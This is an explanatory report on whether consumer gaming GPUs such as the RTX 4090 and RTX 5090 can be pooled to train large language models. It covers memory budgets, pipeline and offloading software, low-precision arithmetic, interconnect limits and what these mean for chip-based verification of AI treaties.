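# Gaming GPUs pooled for large-model training

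## What separates a gaming GPU from a data-center chip

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw computer games, which repeat the same small calculations for millions of pixels in every frame. Training a neural network is also repetitive, since it consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The American company NVIDIA now sells GPUs for both purposes. Its gaming GPUs, also called consumer GPUs, are cards that anyone can buy and plug into a home computer. The most powerful in recent years are the RTX 4090 (2022) and the RTX 5090 (2025). Its data-center chips, such as the A100, H100 and H200, go into servers that train and run AI models, and the A100 and H100 have no display connector. NVIDIA also sells workstation GPUs, such as the RTX PRO 6000, which are meant for professional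 design and rendering and have far more memory than gaming GPUs.

Gaming GPUs and data-center chips do the same kind of arithmetic. This raises the question of whether people can pool gaming cards to train large AI models and, if so, how that would affect agreements that would limit AI by tracking chips.

A treaty restricting AI training would rest on chip-level verification, which means checking compliance by tracking where the relevant chips are and what they do. Inspectors could use makers' production records to trace chips to their buyers, then confirm that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. This is easiest when chips are expensive, come from a few makers and sit by the thousand in large buildings, but gaming GPUs are sold to the public by the million. If enough of them can stand in for data-center chips, a register must either cover chips in private homes or leave a gap.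 The size of that gap depends first on what a gaming GPU lacks compared with a data-center chip.

### What training does and what it keeps in memory

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by matrices of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeats three steps many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of text runs through the layers from first to last, and the model predicts each next word or word fragment. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction error. In the weight update, a procedure called the optimizer uses the gradients to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

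Throughout this cycle, the memory has to hold the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state, a set of running averages of past gradients that the optimizer uses to size each step. It also has to hold the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass needs them again. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted 12 bytes per weight before activations in their paper on *MEPipe*, a system for training on RTX 4090s that came mainly from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The weight and its gradient take 4 bytes in a 16-bit format, and the state of the widely used Adam optimizer takes 8. A model with 13 billion weights therefore needs 156 gigabytes (GB) before activations, which is more than any single chip discussed here can hold. Activations often add a large amount to that total.

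The other reason to use many chips is to finish training sooner. For *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only about 2 billion weights on RTX 5090s. The run used 22,514 GPU-hours, which would have taken one card more than two and a half years. It finished in under 18 days, using 24 cards at first and 96 later.

Engineers divide the work among chips in several ways, and usually combine them:

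- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different share of the text. The copies have to combine their gradients once per cycle, after the backward pass.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices inside each layer. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer, in both passes, so this method needs very fast links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of successive layers. A chip passes on only the activations at the boundary of its group (and gradients on the way back), but it sits idle whenever it is waiting for its neighbour.

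Tensor parallelism is the one that suits gaming GPUs badly. Both Tsinghua groups left it out of their gaming-GPU runs for that reason.

### The specifications side by side

A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on numbers with fractions (FLOPs) it performs per second. A TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Speed depends on how many bits each number occupies. BF16, a 16-bit format, is the common standard for training. FP8, an 8-bit format, roughly doubles peak speed and halves storage but rounds more coarsely. The speedup is smaller in practice. Luo and colleagues ran 72% of their arithmetic in FP8 and the rest in 16 bits, which made training 1.36 times as fast as with BF16 alone.

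An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one H100 chip. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is about 990 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA advertises 1,979, but that figure applies only with sparsity, a technique that speeds up multiplication when many of the weights are zero. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so all speeds below are for dense matrices.

| Chip | Kind | 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | Power | Price per hour |
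|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | data-center | 312 | none | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 W | $1.79 |
| H100 / H200 | data-center | 990 | 1,979 | 80 / 141 GB | 3.35 / 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W | $4.00 (H200) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | workstation | 504 | 1,008 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 600 W | $1.89 |
| RTX 4090 | gaming | 165 (330) | 330 (661) | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 450 W | $0.06–$2.00 |
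| RTX 5090 | gaming | 210 (419) | 419 (838) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 575 W | $0.31 (owner's cost) |

The speeds, memory sizes and power ratings are NVIDIA's figures, some of them compiled by Luo and colleagues. Link speeds are totals for both directions. The data-center chips use NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, while the gaming and workstation cards use PCIe, the general-purpose slot in PCs. The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and an RTX 5090 comes close to an A100.

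The prices are of different kinds. The A100, H200 and RTX PRO 6000 figures are asking prices on a public rental platform in August 2026. The RTX 4090 range comes from the *RTX 4090* listing on the rental marketplace Vast.ai, and the RTX 5090 figure is Luo and colleagues' estimate of what they pay to own and power their cards.

On paper, the RTX 4090 gaming card is slightly faster than the A100 data-center chip, at 330 against 312 TFLOP/s, using the larger of the 4090's two 16-bit figures. But it has 30% of the A100's memory and about a tenth of its link speed, so its processors are harder to keep supplied with data. Software can partly make up for this by splitting the model more finely or by recomputing activations instead of storing them.

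Sun and colleagues timed short training runs of Llama, Meta's open family of models, on 64 RTX 4090s and on 32 A100s. One cycle of the 13-billion-weight model took 5.9 seconds on the 4090s and 6.1 on the A100s. The two clusters were also nearly tied at 7 billion weights, and at 34 billion the A100s were about 5% ahead. So it took two 4090s to match one A100, even though the two chips are level on the specification sheet. Most of the 4090's shortfall comes from something other than its memory and links.

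### Why one card has two peak speeds

A GPU does its matrix arithmetic in units called tensor cores. To produce one entry of an output matrix, a tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running sum. The inputs may be 16 bits wide while the sum is kept in either 16 or 32 bits, a choice called the accumulation precision. This choice matters because the sums are long. In the 13-billion-weight Llama, a typical entry adds up 5,120 products. Once a running sum in the 16-bit format FP16 is about two thousand times larger than the next product, adding that product doesn't change the sum, while a 32-bit sum keeps such small contributions.

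NVIDIA publishes two peak speeds for its gaming GPUs. The RTX 4090 reaches 330.3 TFLOP/s with 16-bit sums and 165.2 with 32-bit sums, and the RTX 5090 reaches 419 and 209.5. The A100 and H100 run at the same speed either way. The table gives the 32-bit figure first and the 16-bit figure in brackets.

The RTX 5090's tensor cores run at half speed when they keep sums in 32 bits instead of 16, which seems to be a product decision more than a limit of the silicon. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses the same chip design with about a tenth more tensor cores and a slightly faster clock. Those two differences account exactly for its 20% lead with 16-bit sums. NVIDIA lists the workstation card at the same 503.8 TFLOP/s with 32-bit sums. Luo and colleagues describe the gaming card's tensor cores as artificially limited.

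Marketing figures can double the peak again by assuming sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* lists the RTX 5090 at 1,676 TFLOP/s in FP8, four times its dense peak with 32-bit sums, because the figure assumes both sparsity and 16-bit sums. NVIDIA's 2022 paper on the RTX 4090 listed 660.6 TFLOP/s in FP8 with either 16-bit or 32-bit sums, but its later paper on the 50 series cut the card's 32-bit figure to 330.3. The table follows the later paper.

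Current practice suggests that the lower peak applies to training. NVIDIA describes 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit accumulation as the mode for training, and Sun and colleagues chose it so that their models would converge as they do on an A100. Somewhat higher speeds may be possible. Sun and colleagues suggest that rewriting low-level routines could recover part of the lost speed, and Luo and colleagues note that the H200 keeps only 22 effective bits in its FP8 sums, so training may not strictly need a full 32 bits. But until someone trains a sizeable model on gaming cards with narrower sums, the higher peak is best treated as an upper limit.

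The choice of peak speed changes how efficient a gaming cluster looks. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Sun and colleagues report an MFU of 35% for the 13-billion-weight model, because they divide the 116 TFLOP/s they measured by the peak of 330. Dividing by 165, the peak for 32-bit sums, gives 70%, and their A100s reached 71% of their own peak. The accumulation limit therefore accounts for almost all of the gap with the A100s, leaving little to attribute to memory and links, at least on 64 cards with a scheduling method built for the purpose and a network of 100 gigabits per second between servers. Luo and colleagues report 73% on RTX 5090s using the peak for 32-bit sums, so their result is about level with that of Sun and colleagues, although the published percentages differ by a factor of two.

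The same ambiguity affects any count of gaming GPUs in H100-equivalents. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 of an H100 by the upper figure and 0.21 by the lower, and an RTX 4090 counts as 0.33 or 0.17. A million RTX 5090s therefore come to about 420,000 or 210,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which specification figure is used. Both totals also overstate the cards' usefulness for training, because the unit measures only arithmetic, not memory or links.

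### The price of computing power

Gaming GPUs attract model builders because they provide computation at a low price. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the AI policy think tank IAPS, found before the price rises of 2026 that high-end gaming GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and gave about three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But it also estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming GPUs in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

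Sun and colleagues compared gaming and data-center servers by purchase price and measured speed. In October 2024, a server with eight A100s cost about $150,000 and one with eight RTX 4090s about $30,000. The gaming server was half as fast at a fifth of the price, making it 2.5 times as cost-effective. It also used more electricity for the same output, since two 4090s draw 900 watts and one A100 draws 400. They estimate that at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, lower power bills would take about 24 years to offset the A100 server's higher price.

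Luo and colleagues calculated how many operations a dollar buys on newer chips at peak 16-bit speed with 32-bit sums. The RTX 5090 gives 2.43 billion billion, against 0.96 for the RTX PRO 6000, 0.89 for the H200 and 0.63 for the A100. The comparison favors the gaming card because its $0.31 an hour is the group's own cost for hardware and electricity, spread over five years, while the other prices are rental rates that include a profit. The group had little choice, because NVIDIA's licence terms bar the use of its gaming-card drivers in data centers, which keeps the RTX 5090 off most public rental platforms.

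Gaming GPUs have become much more expensive. The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review. In September 2026, TechSpot published *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*. By November, the cheapest air-cooled versions cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. Graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

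Over five years of continuous use, the extra $4,000 adds about nine cents an hour. If Luo and colleagues bought at the launch price, paying the new price would raise their cost to about $0.40 an hour, and a dollar would still buy about twice as much peak arithmetic as it does on a rented H200. A buyer who replaced the cards after two years would lose much more of that advantage.

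## Fitting a large model into 24 or 32 gigabytes

At 12 bytes per weight, a model with 2 billion weights fills the 24 GB of an RTX 4090, and one with about 2.7 billion fills the 32 GB of an RTX 5090. Activations also need memory, so the practical limit is lower. In the single-card tests of 4-bit training in *Quartet II* (2026), the largest model that fit on an RTX 5090 had 1.1 billion weights. Training a larger model on gaming cards requires splitting the data held in memory, recomputing it, shrinking it or storing it elsewhere, and nearly all of these methods slow training.

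### What each card has to hold

When many cards share a model, each card's share must fit in its own memory. Suppose engineers split the layers into p pipeline stages, with one card per stage, and run d of these pipelines in parallel on different text. For a model with m weights, Sun and colleagues give the fixed memory load on each card as 4m/p + 8m/(d × p) bytes.

Each card stores weights and gradients (4 bytes per parameter) only for its own layers, so they take up less of its memory as the number of stages grows. Adding pipelines does not reduce this memory, because every pipeline needs its own copy of the weights. Software can spread the optimizer state (8 bytes per parameter) over every card in the cluster. Each card also needs room for activations and temporary results. If the total exceeds 24 GB, the run stops with an out-of-memory error.

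Sun and colleagues' largest test, a Llama model with 34 billion weights on 64 RTX 4090s, came close to that limit. The table shows the load per card for two arrangements.

| Gigabytes per card | 8 stages, 8 pipelines | 16 stages, 4 pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Optimizer | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Remainder of the 24 GB | 0.6 | 9.1 |

The optimizer takes more than the 4.25 GB the formula predicts. The training software, Megatron-LM, appears to keep an extra 32-bit copy of the weights, which would bring the total to 12 bytes per weight. With 8 stages, almost no memory is left. With 16, Sun and colleagues put the space for activations at about 5 GB, so temporary results and the software presumably take the other 4 GB.

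Five gigabytes is very little compared with the activations that training produces. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* that a Llama model with 8 billion weights produces 68 GB of activations from a single text of 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Activations grow in proportion to the length of the text, the number of layers and their width. By that scaling, the 34-billion-weight model would produce roughly 50 GB from one text of 4,096 tokens, the length Sun and colleagues used.

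### Pipeline stages and idle cards

Adding pipeline stages does not reduce the memory the first card needs for activations. The card processes a text, passes the result on and starts the next text. It can run the backward pass for the first text only after all the later stages have finished their forward and backward passes on it. In a pipeline of p stages, the card has by then processed about p texts and stored activations for all of them. Since it holds one p-th of the layers, these take about as much memory as the activations of one text across the whole model.

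Splitting the model into stages also leaves cards idle at the start and end of each cycle, while the pipeline fills and drains. If a pipeline has p stages and handles n texts per cycle, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + n). With 16 stages and 32 texts, that is 32%. More texts per cycle would reduce it, but very large batches can hinder learning. Llama 2 used 1,024 texts per weight update, and a bigger cluster has to divide those among more pipelines. With 2,048 cards and 8 stages per pipeline, each pipeline would get only 4 texts, and the cards would be idle 64% of the time.

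One way to reduce idle time is to cut each text into pieces and give them to different cards. Sun and colleagues tried this on the 13-billion-weight model with an established scheduling method. Cutting texts in two lowered the idle share from 64% to 47% and the time per cycle from 3.6 to 3.2 seconds. Cutting them in four lowered the idle share to 30%, but the cycle took 3.8 seconds, longer than with no cutting. Cards that share a text have to exchange results at every layer, and smaller pieces make the arithmetic less efficient.

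### Recomputing activations

Software can also discard most activations during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. It keeps only the input to each layer and reruns the layer from there. Sun and colleagues put the saving at 90% of activation memory, with 33% more computation. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so repeating the forward pass adds a fourth unit of work to the original three.

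Storing activations in the computer's main memory and fetching them back would avoid recomputing them, but it is slower on gaming cards. Luo, Gao and colleagues timed both options on an RTX 4090 and found that recomputing a layer's activations was 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as reloading them. They note that recomputation is common even in data centers whose chips have enough memory.

### Cutting each text into slices

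Sun and colleagues' MEPipe reduces activation memory without repeating any work. In a language model, each token depends only on the tokens before it, so MEPipe can send the first slice of a text through the pipeline before the second slice starts. Each card keeps a few intermediate results from the first slice, which are used to process the second. The backward pass processes the slices in reverse order.

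An earlier system, TeraPipe, also sliced texts, but it finished every forward pass before starting any backward pass, so it had to store the activations of all the texts at once. MEPipe starts the backward pass as soon as the first text has gone through. The card then alternates between a backward pass on an old slice, which frees memory, and a forward pass on a new one.

With four stages and two slices per text, for example, each slice leaves an eighth of a text's activations on each card. The first card runs five forward passes before its first backward pass, so it stores five eighths of a text's activations instead of a whole text's. For the 34-billion-weight model, MEPipe used 16 stages and 16 slices. Sun and colleagues' formulas then give a peak of about 12% of one text's activations, or some 6 GB by the rough estimate above, and an idle share of 3% instead of 32%. The scheduler can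 reduce memory further by delaying some forward passes. In one four-stage example, this halved the activation memory but raised the idle share by half.

Slicing slows computation because GPUs multiply large matrices more efficiently than small ones. Going from one slice to eight slowed each layer by 12.6%. Later slices also take longer than earlier ones because their calculations involve more preceding text. MEPipe fills the resulting idle time with calculations that no other card is waiting for, which made training 9.4% faster in a test on the 13-billion-weight model.

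### What the MEPipe experiment measured

The gaming cluster had eight servers with eight RTX 4090s each. The comparison cluster had four servers with eight A100s each. NVLink connected the A100s within each server, and the network between servers was eight times as fast as the gaming cluster's. Both clusters processed 128 texts per cycle. Sun and colleagues removed two layers from each Llama model to balance the load across the stages.

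| Llama model | Cycle time, 64 RTX 4090s | Cycle time, 32 A100s | Speed per RTX 4090 | Speed per A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 3.17 s | 3.22 s | 111.7 TFLOP/s | 220.4 TFLOP/s |
| 13 billion | 5.85 s | 6.13 s | 116.0 TFLOP/s | 221.4 TFLOP/s |
| 34 billion | 17.04 s | 16.17 s | 101.5 TFLOP/s | 213.9 TFLOP/s |

Utilization on the RTX 4090s, measured against their peak speed for 32-bit sums, fell from 70% at 13 billion weights (published as 35%) to 61% at 34 billion, while on the A100s it fell only from 71% to 69%. Tight memory probably explains much of the difference, since the largest model needed twice as many stages and four times as many slices as the other two.

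On the same gaming cards, the scheduling software MEPipe trained models 1.09 times as fast as the best alternative at 7 billion weights, 1.36 times at 13 billion and 1.22 times at 34 billion. At 34 billion, three of the four alternatives ran out of memory, and the fourth fitted the model in by recomputing activations and splitting texts between cards.

Sun and colleagues calculated a 2.5-fold cost advantage by treating the two clusters as equally fast. Adjusted for the measured cycle times, the advantage is 2.6-fold for a model with 13 billion weights and 2.4-fold for one with 34 billion.

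Sun and colleagues timed short training runs and did not train a model to completion. Each test ran for 100 cycles, and they averaged the last ten. The runs were too short to show whether a model would learn properly or how often gaming cards would fail over several weeks. They estimate that failures would add less than 5% to the cost of running a thousand RTX 4090s, but they base this on failure rates for A100s. They also imitated clusters of up to 2,048 cards by giving their 64 cards fewer texts per cycle, which reproduces the idle time of a large cluster but not the traffic between hundreds of pipelines.

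### Keeping the model in host memory

Offloading keeps part of the data used in training in host memory, the computer's ordinary memory. Host memory is cheaper and can be many times larger than the card's own, but the card reads it much more slowly. An RTX 4090 reads its own memory at about 1,000 GB/s and host memory at no more than 32 GB/s. Offloading works well when the card can calculate with one layer while the next one loads. A layer takes the same time to load however many tokens then pass through it, so the software processes as many tokens as it can per load.

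Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, applied memory-saving measures step by step to an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB. Without them, the card could train a model with 0.5 billion weights but not one with 1.5 billion. They first recomputed activations and stored the optimizer state in 16 bits instead of 32. Then they moved the optimizer state, the main copy of the weights and the remaining stored activations to host memory. They also split the largest temporary calculations into chunks, which let the card process 24 texts at a time with a 3-billion-weight model, up from 10.

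Batches of this size gave the card enough work to cover even the time spent transferring gradients. In the end the card held only two layers at a time, one in use and one in transit, and could train a 7-billion-weight model at 1,400 tokens per second, 70% of its peak speed. The model took up about 54 GB of host memory, near the limit for a high-end gaming PC. On four RTX 4090s, the same software trained a 32-billion-weight model at 3,400 tokens per second and 51% utilization.

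Speed tests like these show that a model fits, but not that a full training run is practical. By a common rule of thumb, training from scratch needs at least 20 tokens of text per weight, or 640 billion tokens for a model with 32 billion weights. At 3,400 tokens per second, that would take the four-card workstation about six years. The largest model that Schultheis and Alistarh trained from scratch had 1.5 billion weights, and they used at most 30 billion tokens.

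Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned the larger models, which means they continued training finished models on a small amount of specialized text. Fine-tuning every weight takes the same memory as training from scratch but far less arithmetic. On one RTX 4090, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics problems in about 30 minutes. Its score on such problems, with no worked examples in the prompt, rose from 6% to about 36%.

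In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep all the weights, gradients and optimizer state in host memory and copy one layer at a time to the GPU. A single H200 in a machine with 1.5 terabytes of host memory could train a model with 120 billion weights. An RTX 3090, an older gaming card with 24 GB, trained a 14-billion-weight model at 341 tokens per second, using 104 GB of host memory. At that speed, training the model on 20 tokens per weight would take 26 years. Yuan and colleagues designed the system for fine-tuning and tested its accuracy only on that. Their fine-tuned models scored about the same on a set of mathematics problems as models fine-tuned with conventional software.

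With this design, the card's memory still limits the width of a layer but no longer the number of layers. When Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 to 180 layers, its memory use on the chip stayed at 3.8 GB. When they made the layers three times as wide, it rose to 21.8 GB, nearly all the memory on an RTX 4090. They ran both tests on a data-center chip with a very fast link to host memory, so only the memory figures apply to gaming cards. A model with much wider layers would again force engineers to split each layer between cards, which works badly over slow links.

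Luo, Gao and colleagues combined offloading with pipelines in a system called RoundPipe. In an ordinary pipeline each card keeps its own layers, so every card waits for the one with the most work, and they found that cards could be idle up to 30% of the time. Offloading keeps the weights in host memory, so any card can take the next piece of work. RoundPipe hands out the pieces in turn and reduces idle time to under 4.5%. It also lets the processor update the weights while the cards start the next cycle, so each cycle uses weights that are one update old. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this delay did not harm learning.

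On a server with eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe was 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing systems for models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. RoundPipe is meant for fine-tuning, but these tests updated every weight, so the speeds also apply to training from scratch. A test with a 235-billion-weight model used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, so it is weak evidence about training such a model from scratch.

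Offloading moves the memory requirement to another part of the computer. RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of host memory per weight, more than the basic 12, because it keeps the weights and gradients in both 16-bit and 32-bit form. The 32-billion-weight model needed at least 650 GB, which is ordinary for a server but far more than a home computer has.

### Fewer bits per number

Training in FP8 saves time more reliably than it saves memory. In Schultheis and Alistarh's tests on one RTX 4090, it was 20% faster than 16-bit training for a model with 0.5 billion weights and 59% faster for one with 7 billion. The gradients and the main copy of the weights stayed in 16 bits. FP8 can halve the memory used by some stored activations, but software that recomputes whole layers stores few of them. With such software, FP8 used slightly more memory than 16-bit training because converting between formats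 takes extra space.

FP8 seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Luo, Cui and colleagues, who trained Puro-2B in FP8 from the start, compared the two formats on five smaller test models and found slightly larger prediction errors with FP8. They estimate the loss is equivalent to wasting 2% of the computation. Schultheis and Alistarh warn that low-precision training often works in short runs and breaks down in long ones. Puro-2B's training run of 1.4 trillion tokens is some evidence against that worry, at least for a model of its size.

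Four-bit training may add more speed. In *Quartet II*'s RTX 5090 tests, the 1.1-billion-weight model processed 52,000 tokens per second in a 4-bit format and 28,000 in BF16. About 60% of the running time went to operations that the 4-bit method does not affect, and that share should shrink as models grow.

### Why an early benchmark found a fifty-fold gap

Older measurements make gaming cards look almost useless for training. In *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared servers with eight RTX 4090s to servers with eight A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. They reported that the A800s were more than 50 times as fast, except in 4-bit tests that might not have produced a working model.

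The paper's tables show a smaller gap when both servers use the same method. For a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the ratio was about 42 with the weights split across the cards and 4 to 6 with offloading. The fifty-fold figure seems to compare the fastest method on each server, and the fastest methods on the A800s did not fit on the RTX 4090s.

The test conditions also put the gaming cards at a great disadvantage. Each card processed one text of 350 tokens at a time, so it spent most of the cycle waiting for weights to arrive and had very little to calculate once they did. When Zhang and colleagues used the largest batch that each server could hold, the best RTX 4090 result rose to 3,595 tokens per second, against 27,937 for the A800s, which were about eight times as fast. With recomputation and offloading on both servers, the A800s were less than three times as fast.

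Later software narrowed the gap further by sending less data between cards and overlapping the transfers with computation. Schultheis and Alistarh raised the speed of a 14-billion-weight model on four RTX 4090s from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second by replacing only the standard communication routines. MEPipe reduced the number of RTX 4090s needed to match one A100 to two.

Luo, Gao and colleagues report an even smaller gap. RoundPipe on eight RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed of the best existing software on eight A800s, and at rental prices of $2.32 and $8.16 an hour, the gaming server was much cheaper for the same work. But this compares new software on the RTX 4090s with older software on the A800s, where RoundPipe ran up to 1.47 times as fast as the older software. The RTX 4090's peak speed with 32-bit sums is only 53% of the A800's, so either the older software left much of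 the A800s' speed unused or the RTX 4090s kept their sums in 16 bits. Two RTX 4090s per A100 is the safer estimate for planning a long training run.

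## Moving data between cards without fast links

The estimate of two RTX 4090s per A100 holds only for software that sends little data between cards. Such software is necessary because three separate limits slow the traffic in a gaming cluster:

- Gaming cards have no NVLink, so their data travels over PCIe.
- NVIDIA's driver software blocks direct transfers over PCIe, both between cards and between a card and the server's network adapter.
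- The network between servers is usually slower than in a data center built for training.

An owner can't add NVLink to a card that has no connector for it. But researchers have removed the software limits, and the main obstacle to a faster network is cost.

### The missing NVLink

NVIDIA dropped the NVLink connector from its gaming cards with the RTX 40 series in 2022. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the company wanted the space for AI processing, according to Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090*. The RTX 40 series does not support PCIe 5.0, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA kills NVLink support for Ada Lovelace, a silent death for SLI* points out, although the Windows Central article names it as NVLink's replacement. The RTX 4090 uses PCIe 4.0, which carries up to 32 GB/s in each direction, and the RTX 5090 uses PCIe 5.0, which carries up to 64 GB/s. An H100's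 NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, 14 times as much as the RTX 4090's link and 7 times as much as the RTX 5090's.

Published comparisons of NVLink and PCIe sometimes double the speed gap by mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a 28-fold gap, but it divides NVLink's combined speed in both directions by PCIe 4.0's speed in one direction.

A slower chip needs less data to stay busy. For each TFLOP/s of peak speed (16-bit, with 32-bit sums), an H100 has 0.91 GB/s of link capacity, an RTX 5090 has 0.61 and an RTX 4090 has 0.39. The RTX 5090's ratio is only a third lower than the H100's, but the gap is much larger in practice because the standard driver leaves most of the RTX 5090's link capacity unused.

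### The limits NVIDIA sets in software

In a direct transfer, one card writes straight into another card's memory over PCIe. NVIDIA does not allow this on gaming GPUs. In the thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* on its developer forum, the company confirmed that the RTX 4090 does not support direct transfers and that the driver had wrongly reported support for them. The sending card has to copy the data into host memory, and the receiving card reads it from there.

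A similar restriction applies to traffic between servers. GPUDirect RDMA lets a network adapter read and write a GPU's memory without going through host memory. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* lists it as available on the Tesla and Quadro lines, the company's older names for data-center and workstation cards.

Luo and colleagues, who trained Puro-2B, concluded that software enforces both restrictions and that the RTX 5090's hardware can do both kinds of transfer. They lifted both restrictions on their own servers and published the transfer speeds in August 2026.

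| Test on RTX 5090s | Restricted | Restriction lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Card to card, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Card to card, both directions at once | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Card to card, latency | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s |
| All-reduce, all eight cards in a server | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

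Data parallelism combines gradients with an all-reduce, which adds up the cards' separate results and gives every card the total. The last row shows the effect of direct transfer to the network adapter, and the other rows show the effect of direct transfer between cards.

With the restriction lifted, two cards exchange data at 87% of PCIe 5.0's theoretical limit. Each server has two processors with four cards attached to each. Direct transfer made an all-reduce 2.8 times as fast among the four cards on one processor but only 1.9 times as fast among all eight, probably because traffic between the two halves of the server has to cross the link between the processors. At that point the server's layout limits the speed more than the cards do, and Luo and colleagues suggest that adding a PCIe switch might help.

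They also warn that some cheaper processors handle direct transfers between cards so poorly that going through host memory is faster. Their training method also works with NVIDIA's standard driver, at lower bandwidth.

A university group removed the restrictions on its own gaming cards, and counting cards would not reveal the change. Treaty inspectors therefore could not assume that gaming cards will stay as slow as NVIDIA ships them.

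### The network between servers

Each Puro-2B server has one network adapter with two 200-gigabit ports, connected to the other servers by InfiniBand, a type of network common in computing clusters. The server's eight cards share 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, in each direction. Sun and colleagues' RTX 4090 servers had a quarter of that bandwidth.

Clusters of data-center chips usually have much more network bandwidth per server. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with eight A100s in each server, each with its own 200-gigabit adapter. That is four times the bandwidth per server of the Puro-2B network and 16 times that of the RTX 4090 cluster.

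So far the network has not been the main bottleneck for gaming cards. With both restrictions lifted, the all-reduce slowed from 27.34 GB/s in one server to 19.93 GB/s across three, a loss of about a quarter. Some of that loss probably comes from the adapter's position, because four of the eight cards reach it only through the other processor. Luo and colleagues expect better results with one adapter per processor.

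Some large clusters of data-center chips also run on modest links. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of PCIe A100s with NVLink only between pairs of cards. Each pair first combines its gradients, and the servers' CPUs do the remaining addition. This reached just over 10 GB/s between servers, and the all-reduce tests covered up to 1,440 GPUs. That speed is of the same order as the Puro-2B figures, though the traffic may not have been counted in the same way.

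### How much traffic each method creates

Whether such speeds are enough depends on how engineers divide the work. Narayanan and colleagues give formulas for the traffic in terms of the number of texts processed together (b), the tokens per text (s) and the width of the model (h), which is how many numbers represent each token between layers.

In pipeline parallelism, a card sends b × s × h numbers to the next card in the forward pass and receives the same amount back in the backward pass, where b is the number of texts in the batch, s is their length in tokens and h is the model's width. For one text of 4,096 tokens in the 13-billion-weight Llama, which has a width of 5,120, that is 21 million numbers, or 42 megabytes (MB) in a 16-bit format. A card in the middle of the pipeline sends 84 MB per text over the two passes, which takes an RTX 5090 about 3 milliseconds even with NVIDIA's restrictions.

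Tensor parallelism sends far more data. Each layer has two main blocks, and splitting them across cards requires an all-reduce after each block in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, four in all. Most software performs an all-reduce by passing pieces of the data around a ring. With t cards, each card cuts its data into t pieces. The cards take t − 1 steps to add up the pieces and another t − 1 to distribute the totals, or 2(t − 1) steps in all (*FlexLink*, 2025). Each card sends one piece per step, which adds up to nearly twice the size of its data when t is large. Since the data is b × s × h numbers, each card sends 8 × b × s × h × (t − 1)/t numbers per layer over the four all-reduces.

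With the same text and eight cards, each card sends 294 MB per layer, or 11.7 GB over the model's 40 layers. This is about 140 times as much as in a pipeline.

Based on measured speeds, eight RTX 5090s would spend most of their time waiting for data, because a layer cannot start until the previous layer's totals have arrived. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so one text needs about 320 trillion operations. If each card runs at 73% of its 16-bit peak, the utilization Luo and colleagues reached in their mixed FP8 and 16-bit run, the eight cards finish the arithmetic in 0.26 seconds. Exchanging the data would take another 0.8 seconds with the standard driver or 0.43 with direct transfer. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured, eight A100s need 0.18 seconds for the arithmetic and about 0.04 for the exchange if NVLink runs at its peak.

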